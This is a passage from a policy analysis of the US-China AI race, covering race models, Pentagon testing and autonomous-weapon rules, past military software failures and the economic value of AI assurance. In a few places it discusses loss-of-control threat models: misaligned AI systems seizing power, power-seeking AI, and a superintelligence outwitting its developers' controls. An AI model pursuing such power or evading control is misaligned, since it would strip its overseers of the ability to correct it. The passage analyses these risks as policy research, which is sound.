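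Given the same risks, we can calculate how far caution could lower the United States' chance of leading and still be worthwhile.

| Value of a safe world led by China (v) | Lowest q at which caution still wins | Chance of leading it can give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 16 points |
| 0 | 0.71 | 9 points |
| −1 | 0.75 | 5 points |

A negative v means that safe Chinese leadership would be worse than catastrophe. Some people thought this way about communism during the Cold War, when the slogan was "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. If catastrophe means human extinction, a negative v is hard to defend, since people can survive a dictatorship and perhaps outlast it. A negative v also has the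 odd consequence that a greater risk of Chinese AI ending in catastrophe raises the total. Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out of their model by limiting enmity to 1. Even with v at −1, though, caution is still the better choice in the example if it means losing fewer than five points.

Nobody knows how to convert a delay in days into a change in q. A reporting rule that adds a few days probably changes q very little, while a one-year halt at the frontier could change it a lot. An assurance requirement for aircraft or medical devices would barely affect q or r, and its main benefit, fewer ordinary accidents, isn't in the formula. So the example applies mostly to frontier gates and other rules for frontier developers.

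American speed could also make China less careful. If speed raised c to 0.3 while caution left it at 0.2, caution would be the better policy whenever v was above 0.1, instead of 0.125. The change is small because China leads only a fifth of the time under the policy of speed, and because how a Chinese lead turns out matters little when v is low. A Chinese reaction that reduced America's chance of leading would matter more. If China responded to American speed by racing harder, and q under that policy fell from 0.8 to 0.75, speed would be worth no more than 0.60 + 0.20v. Caution would then be better for every v of zero or more, even if it still put q ten points below the original 0.8, provided that China didn't race as hard against a cautious America.

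### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman discuss a similar gamble, in which the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build the superintelligence. But Katzke and Futerman argue that China faces the same dangers, so it may be willing to hold back if it trusts the United States to do so.

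To show how great those dangers are, they grant supporters of a race that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A nuclear-armed China that saw the United States approaching such an advantage would have a strong reason to attack the project first, perhaps through a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. China might not attack if it failed to see what was at stake, but then it would not be racing the United States. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but enormous data centres and their power use are hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that the United States could spare no time for safety. Espionage adds to the problem, because China could erase the American lead by stealing the work and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

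A successful American project would still be dangerous. To give the United States a decisive advantage, the system would have to surpass every army and every other AI before rivals could respond, so its abilities would probably have grown extremely fast. Developers would have little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. If those methods did work, the few officials or executives in charge would hold a power that no court or legislature could restrain. This might end American democracy, which the race was meant to protect.

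This is a strong argument against racing to superintelligence in order to dominate everyone else. It applies much less to people who expect no decisive advantage and only want American companies to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They also don't fully establish that the race is a stag hunt. They say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they conclude that their opponents' assumptions make it highly probable. A government that put the combined chance of war and loss of control at a few per cent could agree with most of their reasoning and still want to race even if China held back.

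Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI systems with the wrong goals could seize power, or whoever controls AGI could misuse it. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. A series of smaller disruptions could bring down society, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they no longer governed themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one must still address the others. If each had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. They aren't fully independent, however, because misuse and preventive war, as the paper describes them, both assume that AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage or that governments believe it does. Most of the five could also happen without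 a race, so the relevant figure is how much risk a race would add, and the paper's argument that it would add risk is largely qualitative.

They admit that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this point in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). The first danger they describe is that the United States could start a race and be overtaken. On its own this is a weak objection, because a country that refuses to race can also fall behind. The objection is stronger if American behaviour persuades China to race. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they warn that it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. The evidence on Chinese policy is consistent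 with this, although nobody can show how Beijing would respond to American restraint.

Rendall and colleagues are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman about predicting war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and a nuclear power would hesitate to attack another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might run a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Competition could also increase the chance that a crisis over Taiwan ends in war, since Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Both sides might expect to win, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles.

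Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would also increase the risk of loss of control, because it would take time and researchers away from alignment and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. The survey shows that the concern is common in the field, but respondents were forecasting power-seeking AI, not catastrophe, and their answers don't establish what value a government should use for r.

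### Would the winner have a decisive advantage?

Much of the case for a race, and part of the case against it, assumes that AGI or superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for such an advantage. AI capability would have to jump, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual rise. The leader would also have to be able to defeat its rival's nuclear deterrent, since the US couldn't dictate terms to a country that can still destroy American cities. The dispute over whether capability would jump is the same as the dispute over whether automated research would make a small lead insurmountable.

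The political scientist James Fearon examines the nuclear condition in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He doubts that AGI would allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or provide a perfect defence against its missiles. Such a power could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or deliver its weapons by means other than missiles. The attacker could never test the whole operation in advance.

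A first strike would have to be extremely reliable. For a 95% chance of destroying all 300 of a defender's weapons, each attempt would need a success rate of about 99.98%, assuming the attempts succeeded or failed independently. A first strike planned by AI would be an extreme case of a system that nobody can assure, because its first full test would be the war. Even a president with an enormous technological lead might reasonably decide not to risk it.

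Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They also criticise Fearon for discounting superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, and point out that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. This is fair, but anyone who thinks a superintelligence could outwit every defence a nuclear power has prepared should also worry about whether its American developers could control it.

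If Fearon is right, a government has less to gain by racing. The difference between A and B in the RAND model becomes smaller, and v becomes larger, because a United States with a working deterrent could survive Chinese leadership in AI. China would also have less reason to attack an American project, which weakens one of Katzke and Futerman's objections to racing. Deterrence wouldn't make loss of control less likely. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, adds that fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if no such strike were possible, because leaders act on what they believe. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons or undermine societies from within. An American lead wouldn't remove that danger if other people could use the same models.

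### Speeding up for the sake of safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should seek a lead it could use to work on safety and negotiate international rules. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes too much. For it to work, China would have to stand by while the United States built superintelligence and then accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm China without unacceptable losses. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

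Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a different argument for speed, which is that alignment research depends on progress at the frontier. Researchers can't be sure that what they learn from weak models will apply to stronger ones, and future models may do much of the research. If so, slowing down wouldn't reduce r in the worked example. If caution lowered q to 0.7 and left r at 0.2, it would be worth 0.56 + 0.24v, which is less than the value of speed for every v below 1.

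This is a serious objection to a halt in which researchers learn nothing. It is much weaker against testing, monitoring and security, which can reduce the danger from existing models. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, seems to have come from neglecting known precautions rather than from a lack of more advanced models to study.

In her chapter, political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for speed as a way to reduce the risk of war. She considers the period before AGI arrives the most dangerous, because governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. They may then assume the worst and act on it. A faster and more visible transition would shorten this period. AGI might also help afterwards, as a "cognitive infrastructure" that lets leaders simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade before trying either.

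Her historical example is the early nuclear age, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But these crises came after the United States had built the bomb, so getting the technology quickly didn't end the uncertainty or the danger. The example therefore supports openness between rivals more than it supports speed.

Kreps makes her argument conditional on openness, meaning that governments can see signs of each other's progress, such as published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She concedes that this creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a country that is open while its rival is secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. Openness also has a drawback in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where competitors that know each other's capabilities often take fewer precautions. Both views can be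 right, because Kreps is concerned with starting a war by mistake and the model is about building unsafe AI, but openness about progress might then reduce the first danger while increasing the second.

In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that competition is already making AI companies less careful. Leading developers used to hold some models back for many months before release, but the documents they publish with new models now describe outside tests lasting a few days to a few weeks. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. He also notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors relax theirs. All three companies are subject to American or British law, so governments could stop that part of the race without China's agreement.

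## Does military competition reward faster fielding or proven reliability?

In most military competition, one side fields a new system, the other finds a way to counter it, and the cycle repeats. Race models instead treat AGI as a prize that one country wins. An army that waits for proof of reliability may receive equipment the enemy has already learned to defeat, but one that fields equipment sooner may not discover a fault until it has shot down one of its own aircraft.

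### The case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the strongest official case for speed in a January 2026 memo on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but estimated neither risk. His argument depends on fast learning, with units trying out AI in continuous field experiments, reporting back within days and getting updates faster than the enemy can adapt. If he is right, a force that fields an imperfect system early will soon have a better one than a force that spent the same months testing.

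The war in Ukraine supports the case for faster fielding, at least for small drones. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's control signals, and a radio link that works one month may fail the next. Both sides keep changing frequencies and software, and some units now steer drones through a long optical fibre that a jammer can't affect. A drone that spent two years in certification would probably have an outdated radio by the time it reached the front.

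The evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 shows how military software can be updated quickly without skipping testing. The US Air Force helped fly more than 120,000 people out in 17 days, and planned the flights with software from its own programming unit, Kessel Run. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) writes that when the number of flights overloaded the program, the programmers made a series of fixes within 12 hours, using reports from the people scheduling the aircraft. They could do this because they had always worked in short cycles with users, and they still tested each change on a separate copy first. But this was a single mission, and the software was less dangerous than a weapon. A scheduling error could have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it, which is serious but far less dangerous than a faulty missile.

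### What the Pentagon changed

Hegseth's memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles to contracting, hiring and data sharing. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. He also wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. The memo makes tests easier to waive, though it doesn't abolish any particular test or lower any numerical standard. It also orders new measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but none of failures.

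The 30-day target would be hard to combine with high assurance, because each new model needs its own evidence. By the earlier calculation, 1,000 copies running continuously for a month without a failure could show only that a model fails less than about once in 240,000 hours. This limit could matter a great deal for a program that identifies targets, though it hardly matters for one that summarises reports.

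Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's capacity to oversee tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether the armed services test their weapons under realistic conditions. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and gave officials a week to end its contractor support. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

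GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. It oversaw 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025, although GAO attributes that drop to several factors. Remaining staff said they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They may overstate the damage because their colleagues have just lost their jobs, and the changes did streamline some processes, but an office with half its former staff will probably find fewer problems.

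Not every new Pentagon rule favours speed. Guidance that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. US policy permits such weapons. Since 2012, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required senior officials to review them before development and again before deployment, on top of the normal tests, unless the weapon is exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a version of the directive in which three senior officials must approve a weapon at each stage, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent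 military need.

It isn't clear that this review has slowed anything down. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet had to go through it. By August 2023 an official said the process had started but the details were classified. The prospect of a review may have put some developers off, but the review itself didn't delay any weapons for at least the first six years.

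President Trump nonetheless ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. His aim, as quoted by the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. A more basic problem, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, is that people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A narrow definition could exempt a system from even a strict review.

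The Pentagon also refers to competition with other countries in its rules for choosing targets, which it revised in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, quotes a passage that anticipates AI starting actions while people monitor them. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

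On 30 September, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Weapons that look good only on paper will fail this test, but evidence from combat comes after soldiers have begun to depend on the weapon. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate proposal would put a similar command in charge of its own operational tests. If Congress agrees, independent oversight will matter more.

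### How defence engineers decide what is safe enough

Hegseth leaves acceptable risk to the judgement of leaders who think as if they were at war, whereas engineers usually prefer to set it beforehand for each system. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace this engineering practice to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr distinguished the amount of harm a society is willing to tolerate from the level of risk above which somebody must act, called the threshold. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people a year, about the same as the ordinary risks of living. He thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and public institutions should decide which ones to accept.

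Engineers can turn such a limit into a requirement for one component. Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once a year, and regulators will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, or 0.02%. That requires level 3 on the widely used safety integrity level (SIL) scale.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Expected failures in 100,000 demands |
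|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 1,000–10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 10–100 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 1–10 |

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, takes a similar approach. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe and how likely it is. They remove it if possible and otherwise reduce it, and a more senior official must accept any serious risk that remains.

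Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that AI developers have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing its meaning. Developers use "safety" to mean that a model follows their intentions or lacks certain dangerous abilities, whereas in engineering it means that a system won't cause intolerable harm in a particular setting. Khlaaf and West also criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set targets, when they are meant to show that a system meets a target already set. An official who sees familiar words might approve a military system without realising that nobody has done the usual analysis.

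Benchmarks have the same problem. Unlike aircraft certification, a general benchmark tests a model on tasks that may have nothing to do with its military use, so a high score on puzzles is poor evidence that the model can tell an ambulance from an army truck through smoke.

Khlaaf and West doubt that foundation models could meet established thresholds even with proper testing. War produces situations that are missing from the training data, and a general-purpose model has more ways to fail than one built for a single job. Military versions may also share data and software with commercial ones, which gives adversaries more ways to attack them. Errors can build up when one model's output feeds the next. If a targeting process has five steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all five will be right only 77% of the time. Foundation models handle Arabic less well than English.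 Khlaaf and West cite press reports that Israeli forces used them to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic, and that the results helped identify targets in Gaza.

Khlaaf and West rely on other people's evidence rather than their own measurements. They don't test a model against a safety integrity level or estimate how many deaths lower standards have caused. They make a strong case that the Pentagon should test a system for its intended use, however capable models become. Their refusal to use human performance as a standard is harder to accept, because a commander who must choose between an AI translator and an exhausted interpreter needs to know which makes fewer serious mistakes.

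They also blame AI companies for taking decisions about risk away from democratic institutions. Events in 2026 only partly fit that account, because Hegseth, not an AI company, decided to tolerate imperfect alignment. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

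### When military software failed

Weapons with far simpler software than today's AI have already killed people by mistake. Ding examines three disasters in detail and discusses a fourth, the missile strike on a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

| Accident | How software contributed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes* shoots down an Iranian airliner, 1988 | The display made it hard to see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending | 290 |
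| Patriot battery misses a Scud missile at Dhahran, 1991 | A timing error grew while the computer stayed on | 28 |
| Patriot batteries shoot down British and American jets, 2003 | The system misidentified friendly aircraft | 3 |
| USS *John S. McCain* hits an oil tanker, 2017 | Touch-screen controls confused the crew about who was steering | 10 |

The Patriot computer at Dhahran counted time in tenths of a second, and stored one tenth as a binary number that was too small by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, its clock was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. Engineers had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the strike. They hadn't given it priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without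 restarting it.

During the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. A Patriot radar then locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though nobody was hurt. About a week after the Tornado was shot down, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. These three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. The failure rate was lower than 25%, because Patriot crews also tracked many friendly aircraft without firing, but the incidents still frightened pilots.

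Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, wanted the display used on the *Vincennes* to show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. His boss turned him down, more than a decade before the ship fired on an airliner. Without that indicator, sailors had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic during combat. The crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing.

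Ding blames the Pentagon's practice of fixing software requirements first and involving users only at the end, when changes are expensive. He cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70–90% of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage. He recommends short development cycles that involve users from the beginning, and he rejects the idea that a rigid process is automatically safe. He studied only a few cases, chosen to compare theories, so they can't show how often either method leads to accidents.

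This research partly supports Hegseth, because delivering a correction faster would probably have saved 28 people at Dhahran. But it does not support treating tests as blockers. Before the 2003 war, Army testers had found that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile, and nobody fixed the fault or taught crews about it. During earlier development, the Army had gone ahead with production despite major problems in test results. The Patriot programme lacked somebody with the authority to insist on repairs, and a board that exists to waive requirements makes it harder for anyone to do so.

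### Safety devices on nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, a much more dangerous rivalry than the one with China, many American officers objected to devices that prevent unauthorised or accidental nuclear explosions. A nuclear weapon must never explode without the president's order, but it must always work when the president gives one, and these devices might also stop it from working in a war.

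In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the bombs' safety devices, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. Some commanders feared that a lost code would leave them unable to use the weapons during an attack. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros until 1977 so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force disputes this.

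In 1968, during the arms race, the US government set a limit of less than one in a million on the chance that a fire or crash would cause a nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers worked towards this limit with strong links, which block power to the detonators until they receive a deliberate signal, and weak links, which fail early in a fire so that the bomb can no longer go off. But the armed forces were slow to replace older weapons. Weapons engineers worried about how the SRAM-A missile would behave in a fire, yet bombers on alert carried it until Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered it removed in 1990.

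Safety and readiness conflicted, and readiness often took priority for years at a time. But accidents also reduced readiness. The Air Force kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock until 1968, when it ended these flights after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered radioactive material. By then missiles had made the flights less necessary, so they were easier to give up. The safety devices on nuclear weapons didn't stop the United States from deterring the Soviet Union. This history is less helpful on how to assure AI, because engineers can exactly specify a safety device such as a strong link, but not a large language model.

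### What Chinese military writers say

Writers in Chinese defence journals discuss the risks of military AI, which casts doubt on Mahnken's suspicion that China was having no parallel conversation about risk. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of their articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers expect AI to be central to future wars, but many doubt that current systems are trustworthy enough for combat. They worry about poor data, inadequate testing and cyberattacks. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its armed forces have little combat experience of their own to draw on when training or checking a model.

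If Chinese commanders share these doubts, an American test programme that takes a few extra months is less likely to leave US forces behind. But commanders don't have to act on published articles, and a researcher who points out a weakness may be asking for money to fix it. China could still field unreliable systems, especially if its leaders thought the United States was about to do so. The articles do show that Chinese officers have the same reason as American ones to want reliable weapons, since a weapon that malfunctions endangers the side that uses it.

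### Where speed pays and where it doesn't

Speed helps most where mistakes do little harm and users notice them quickly. A reconnaissance drone that loses its signal and crashes in a field costs some money, and its operator knows within minutes. Engineers may learn more from fifty such crashes than from a year of laboratory tests. The same goes for much office software, if somebody checks the output. For such systems, a long approval process would prevent little harm and give an opponent time to adapt. That judgement changes if the drone carries a warhead and chooses its own targets near friendly troops or civilians.

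Air defence falls in between. A crew may have a minute to decide whether to fire, so commanders have good reason to automate, especially against an enemy with faster missiles. But a system that fires 12 times in a war provides little feedback, and each error may kill a pilot. It therefore makes sense to demand strong evidence before use and to deliver corrections quickly afterwards. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that a recent Pentagon memo on shooting down drones bars the armed services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time by removing duplicate work, while keeping the original review. It would help less with an AI model that changes every month, since many of the changes might be material.

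Learning by fielding fails almost completely in nuclear command, because a single mistake could be irreversible. In 1979, data from a training tape entered a US warning system, and computers showed a major Soviet attack. American forces began preparing a response before they recognised the error. Ding himself doubts that continuous software updates are suitable for nuclear command. Competition makes assurance more important, since a false warning is most dangerous when a rival could attack and leaders have only minutes to decide. If a Chinese system reacted faster than an American one, the United States would have reason to protect its missiles and communications so that it could wait, rather than field a quicker system that might mistake a false alarm for an attack.

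## Can reliable AI be an economic advantage over China?

A hospital may still gain from unreliable AI if the work the AI saves outweighs the harm from its mistakes. Jackson (2026) applies this reasoning to countries in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND. He argues that the country with the largest net benefit over many years will win, meaning everything it gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this view, a country could get a new technology later than its rival and still end up ahead because its systems fail less often or do less harm when they fail.

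### The sprint and the marathon

Jackson starts from the five races listed in Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The race to invent AGI is only one of them. The United States and China are also competing to bring AI into their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through their economies, and to supply other countries with chips, data centres and technical standards. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which Kahl and Mitre say both countries should avoid. They think the United States has a narrow lead in invention and a weaker position in the rest.

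In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Jeffrey Ding, who also studied the Patriot and *Vincennes* accidents, says American security officials expect a race to AGI that will be over in a few years, while he expects a much longer contest to spread the use of AI. His view follows from his book on earlier technological revolutions. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), the book argues that technological leadership depends more on spreading inventions than on making them.

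Jackson adds that competitors in this marathon have to live with the consequences of their accidents. He expects many accidents, for reasons the sociologist Charles Perrow gave in *Normal Accidents*. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that no designer foresaw, and if the parts are tightly connected, the failures spread before anyone understands them. Companies are now connecting fast-acting AI agents to power grids, payment systems and supply chains that are already complex and tightly connected.

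He describes four possible futures, all with large benefits from AI but with different accident costs.

| Scenario | What accidents are like | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly small and local | Large net benefit |
| 2 | More frequent or larger, sometimes spreading between firms | Small net benefit |
| 3 | Frequent and large, often spreading through whole industries or countries | Small net cost |
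| 4 | Nearly catastrophic, with repeated damage from other people's systems | Large net cost |

Jackson constructed these scenarios to explore strategy, not as observations or forecasts, and he gives no probabilities for them. He notes that the incidents seen so far have done fairly little damage, mostly to the people or organisations that caused them, which fits the first scenario best.

### How much a small saving is worth

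In scenarios 2 and 3, Jackson compares the winner of the sprint with a runner-up that gets the same technology later but has 5% lower accident costs. The runner-up eventually overtakes the winner in both scenarios. His curves are illustrative, and the 5% is the only number he gives, so the result depends on amounts he doesn't specify.

An example with invented amounts shows how much the result depends on the cost of accidents. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, but the runner-up starts T months after the winner. Accidents cost the winner c a year and the runner-up 5% less, so the winner gains 100 − c a year and the runner-up gains 100 − 0.95c. The runner-up's total gain catches up T(100 − 0.95c)/(0.05c) months after the winner starts. The table assumes T is eight months, the upper end of the estimated US lead in models.

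| Winner's accident costs (c) | Winner's yearly gain | Runner-up's yearly gain | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | 16 months |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | 4 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 14 years |
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 121 years |

A 5% saving therefore matters a great deal if accidents destroy nearly all the benefits of AI, but very little if they destroy a tenth. Scenario 3 is similarly sensitive to the cost of accidents. If accidents cost 102, the winner loses 2 a year while the runner-up gains about 3. If they cost 110, both countries lose money.

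The runner-up would make up for its delay sooner if it saved more or the delay were shorter. If accidents cost 10 and the runner-up halved that, it would still need almost 13 years to make up for an eight-month delay. But the narrow assurance requirement in the earlier example would cause an average delay of only about 18 days. If the requirement halved the country's accident costs, the savings would make up for that delay in less than a year. So even when accident costs are fairly low, the argument can support a requirement limited to the most dangerous uses, where a large share of the harm probably occurs.

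These sums assume that the benefits stay the same every year. A country that used its early gains to improve its AI further, or to lock in foreign customers, would be harder to catch. Jackson also deliberately sets aside futures in which the first country to reach advanced AI gains a massive and lasting advantage, so his argument is no reply to people who expect a decisive strategic advantage. But he points out that the winner may have huge development debts to repay, while latecomers can learn from its mistakes.

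Most of Jackson's recommendations concern resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover after something fails. For example, a company might cap how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, or keep a way to run its warehouse manually. An electricity company might rehearse cutting off a faulty agent without shutting down a whole data centre. These measures need little or no testing before use, so a country could gain some of the advantage he describes without an assurance requirement. China could gain it too, since Jackson finds plans for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response in its AI Plus policy. However, neither government presents such measures as a source of national advantage.

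### Would assurance speed up adoption?

Assurance could also add to the benefits by persuading cautious buyers to use AI. In *Assuring Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen argues that buyers hold back because they can't judge its quality. A hospital director may know that a triage program did well in the vendor's tests, but not how often it will send a seriously ill patient to the back of the queue. Independent tests would give the director evidence to show the hospital's board, and help an insurer set a premium and a regulator decide whether to approve the program.

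Nguyen's main precedent is American aviation. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and pilots can report near misses with some protection from punishment. He says foreign airlines adopted American safety standards because insurers and business partners demanded them. For AI, he proposes a similar reporting system and $50–100 million a year for independent testing. He would rely heavily on large companies to demand evidence from their suppliers, so his plan is closer to a research and procurement programme than to a general requirement.

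Nguyen's example of what happens without assurance is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that reads its users' messages and files and runs commands on their computers. It spread quickly in January 2026. Within days, researchers found serious security flaws and more than 230 malicious packages in its official collection of add-ons, and businesses began to ban it. The bans show that poor security can drive customers away, although he doesn't say how many OpenClaw lost. Its rapid spread also shows that many people will adopt a useful product before anybody has checked it.

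*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026), an article for the foreign policy think tank Stimson Center, focuses more on the public. Klaassen and McDonald expect workers and consumers who think AI is unsafe or unfair to resist it, and want outside evaluations, open governance and help for people whose jobs are at risk. But they concede that China may be years ahead in both deployment and trust, and attribute that trust partly to decades of new technology visibly improving people's lives. If they are right, China gained its advantage in trust without the independent assurance they recommend for the West.

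### What surveys show about trust and use

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports the results of an October 2025 survey on AI by the public relations firm Edelman, which polled about 1,000 people in each of five countries.

| Country | Trust AI | Employees who use AI at work at least weekly |
|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 60% |
| Brazil | 67% | 61% |
| Germany | 39% | 38% |
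| United Kingdom | 36% | 37% |
| United States | 32% | 37% |

AI use is higher in countries where people trust AI more, but the comparison covers only five countries, and many other differences between them could explain the pattern. Chinese respondents tend to trust institutions in general. Edelman (2026) puts average trust in business, government, the media and charities at 80% in China and 47% in the United States. Trust in AI may therefore have little to do with how well anyone has tested it.

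Among Americans who use AI less than once a month, 70% gave distrust of the technology or worry about their data as a reason. This is the most direct support for the trust argument, though people may say they distrust a product when they have no use for it. Use can also create trust. In each of the four countries Edelman compared, people who said AI had helped them understand complex ideas were at least 36 percentage points more likely to trust it than people who said it had made no difference. Americans' trust in AI rose by only two points between November 2023 and October 2025, while their use of it grew rapidly.

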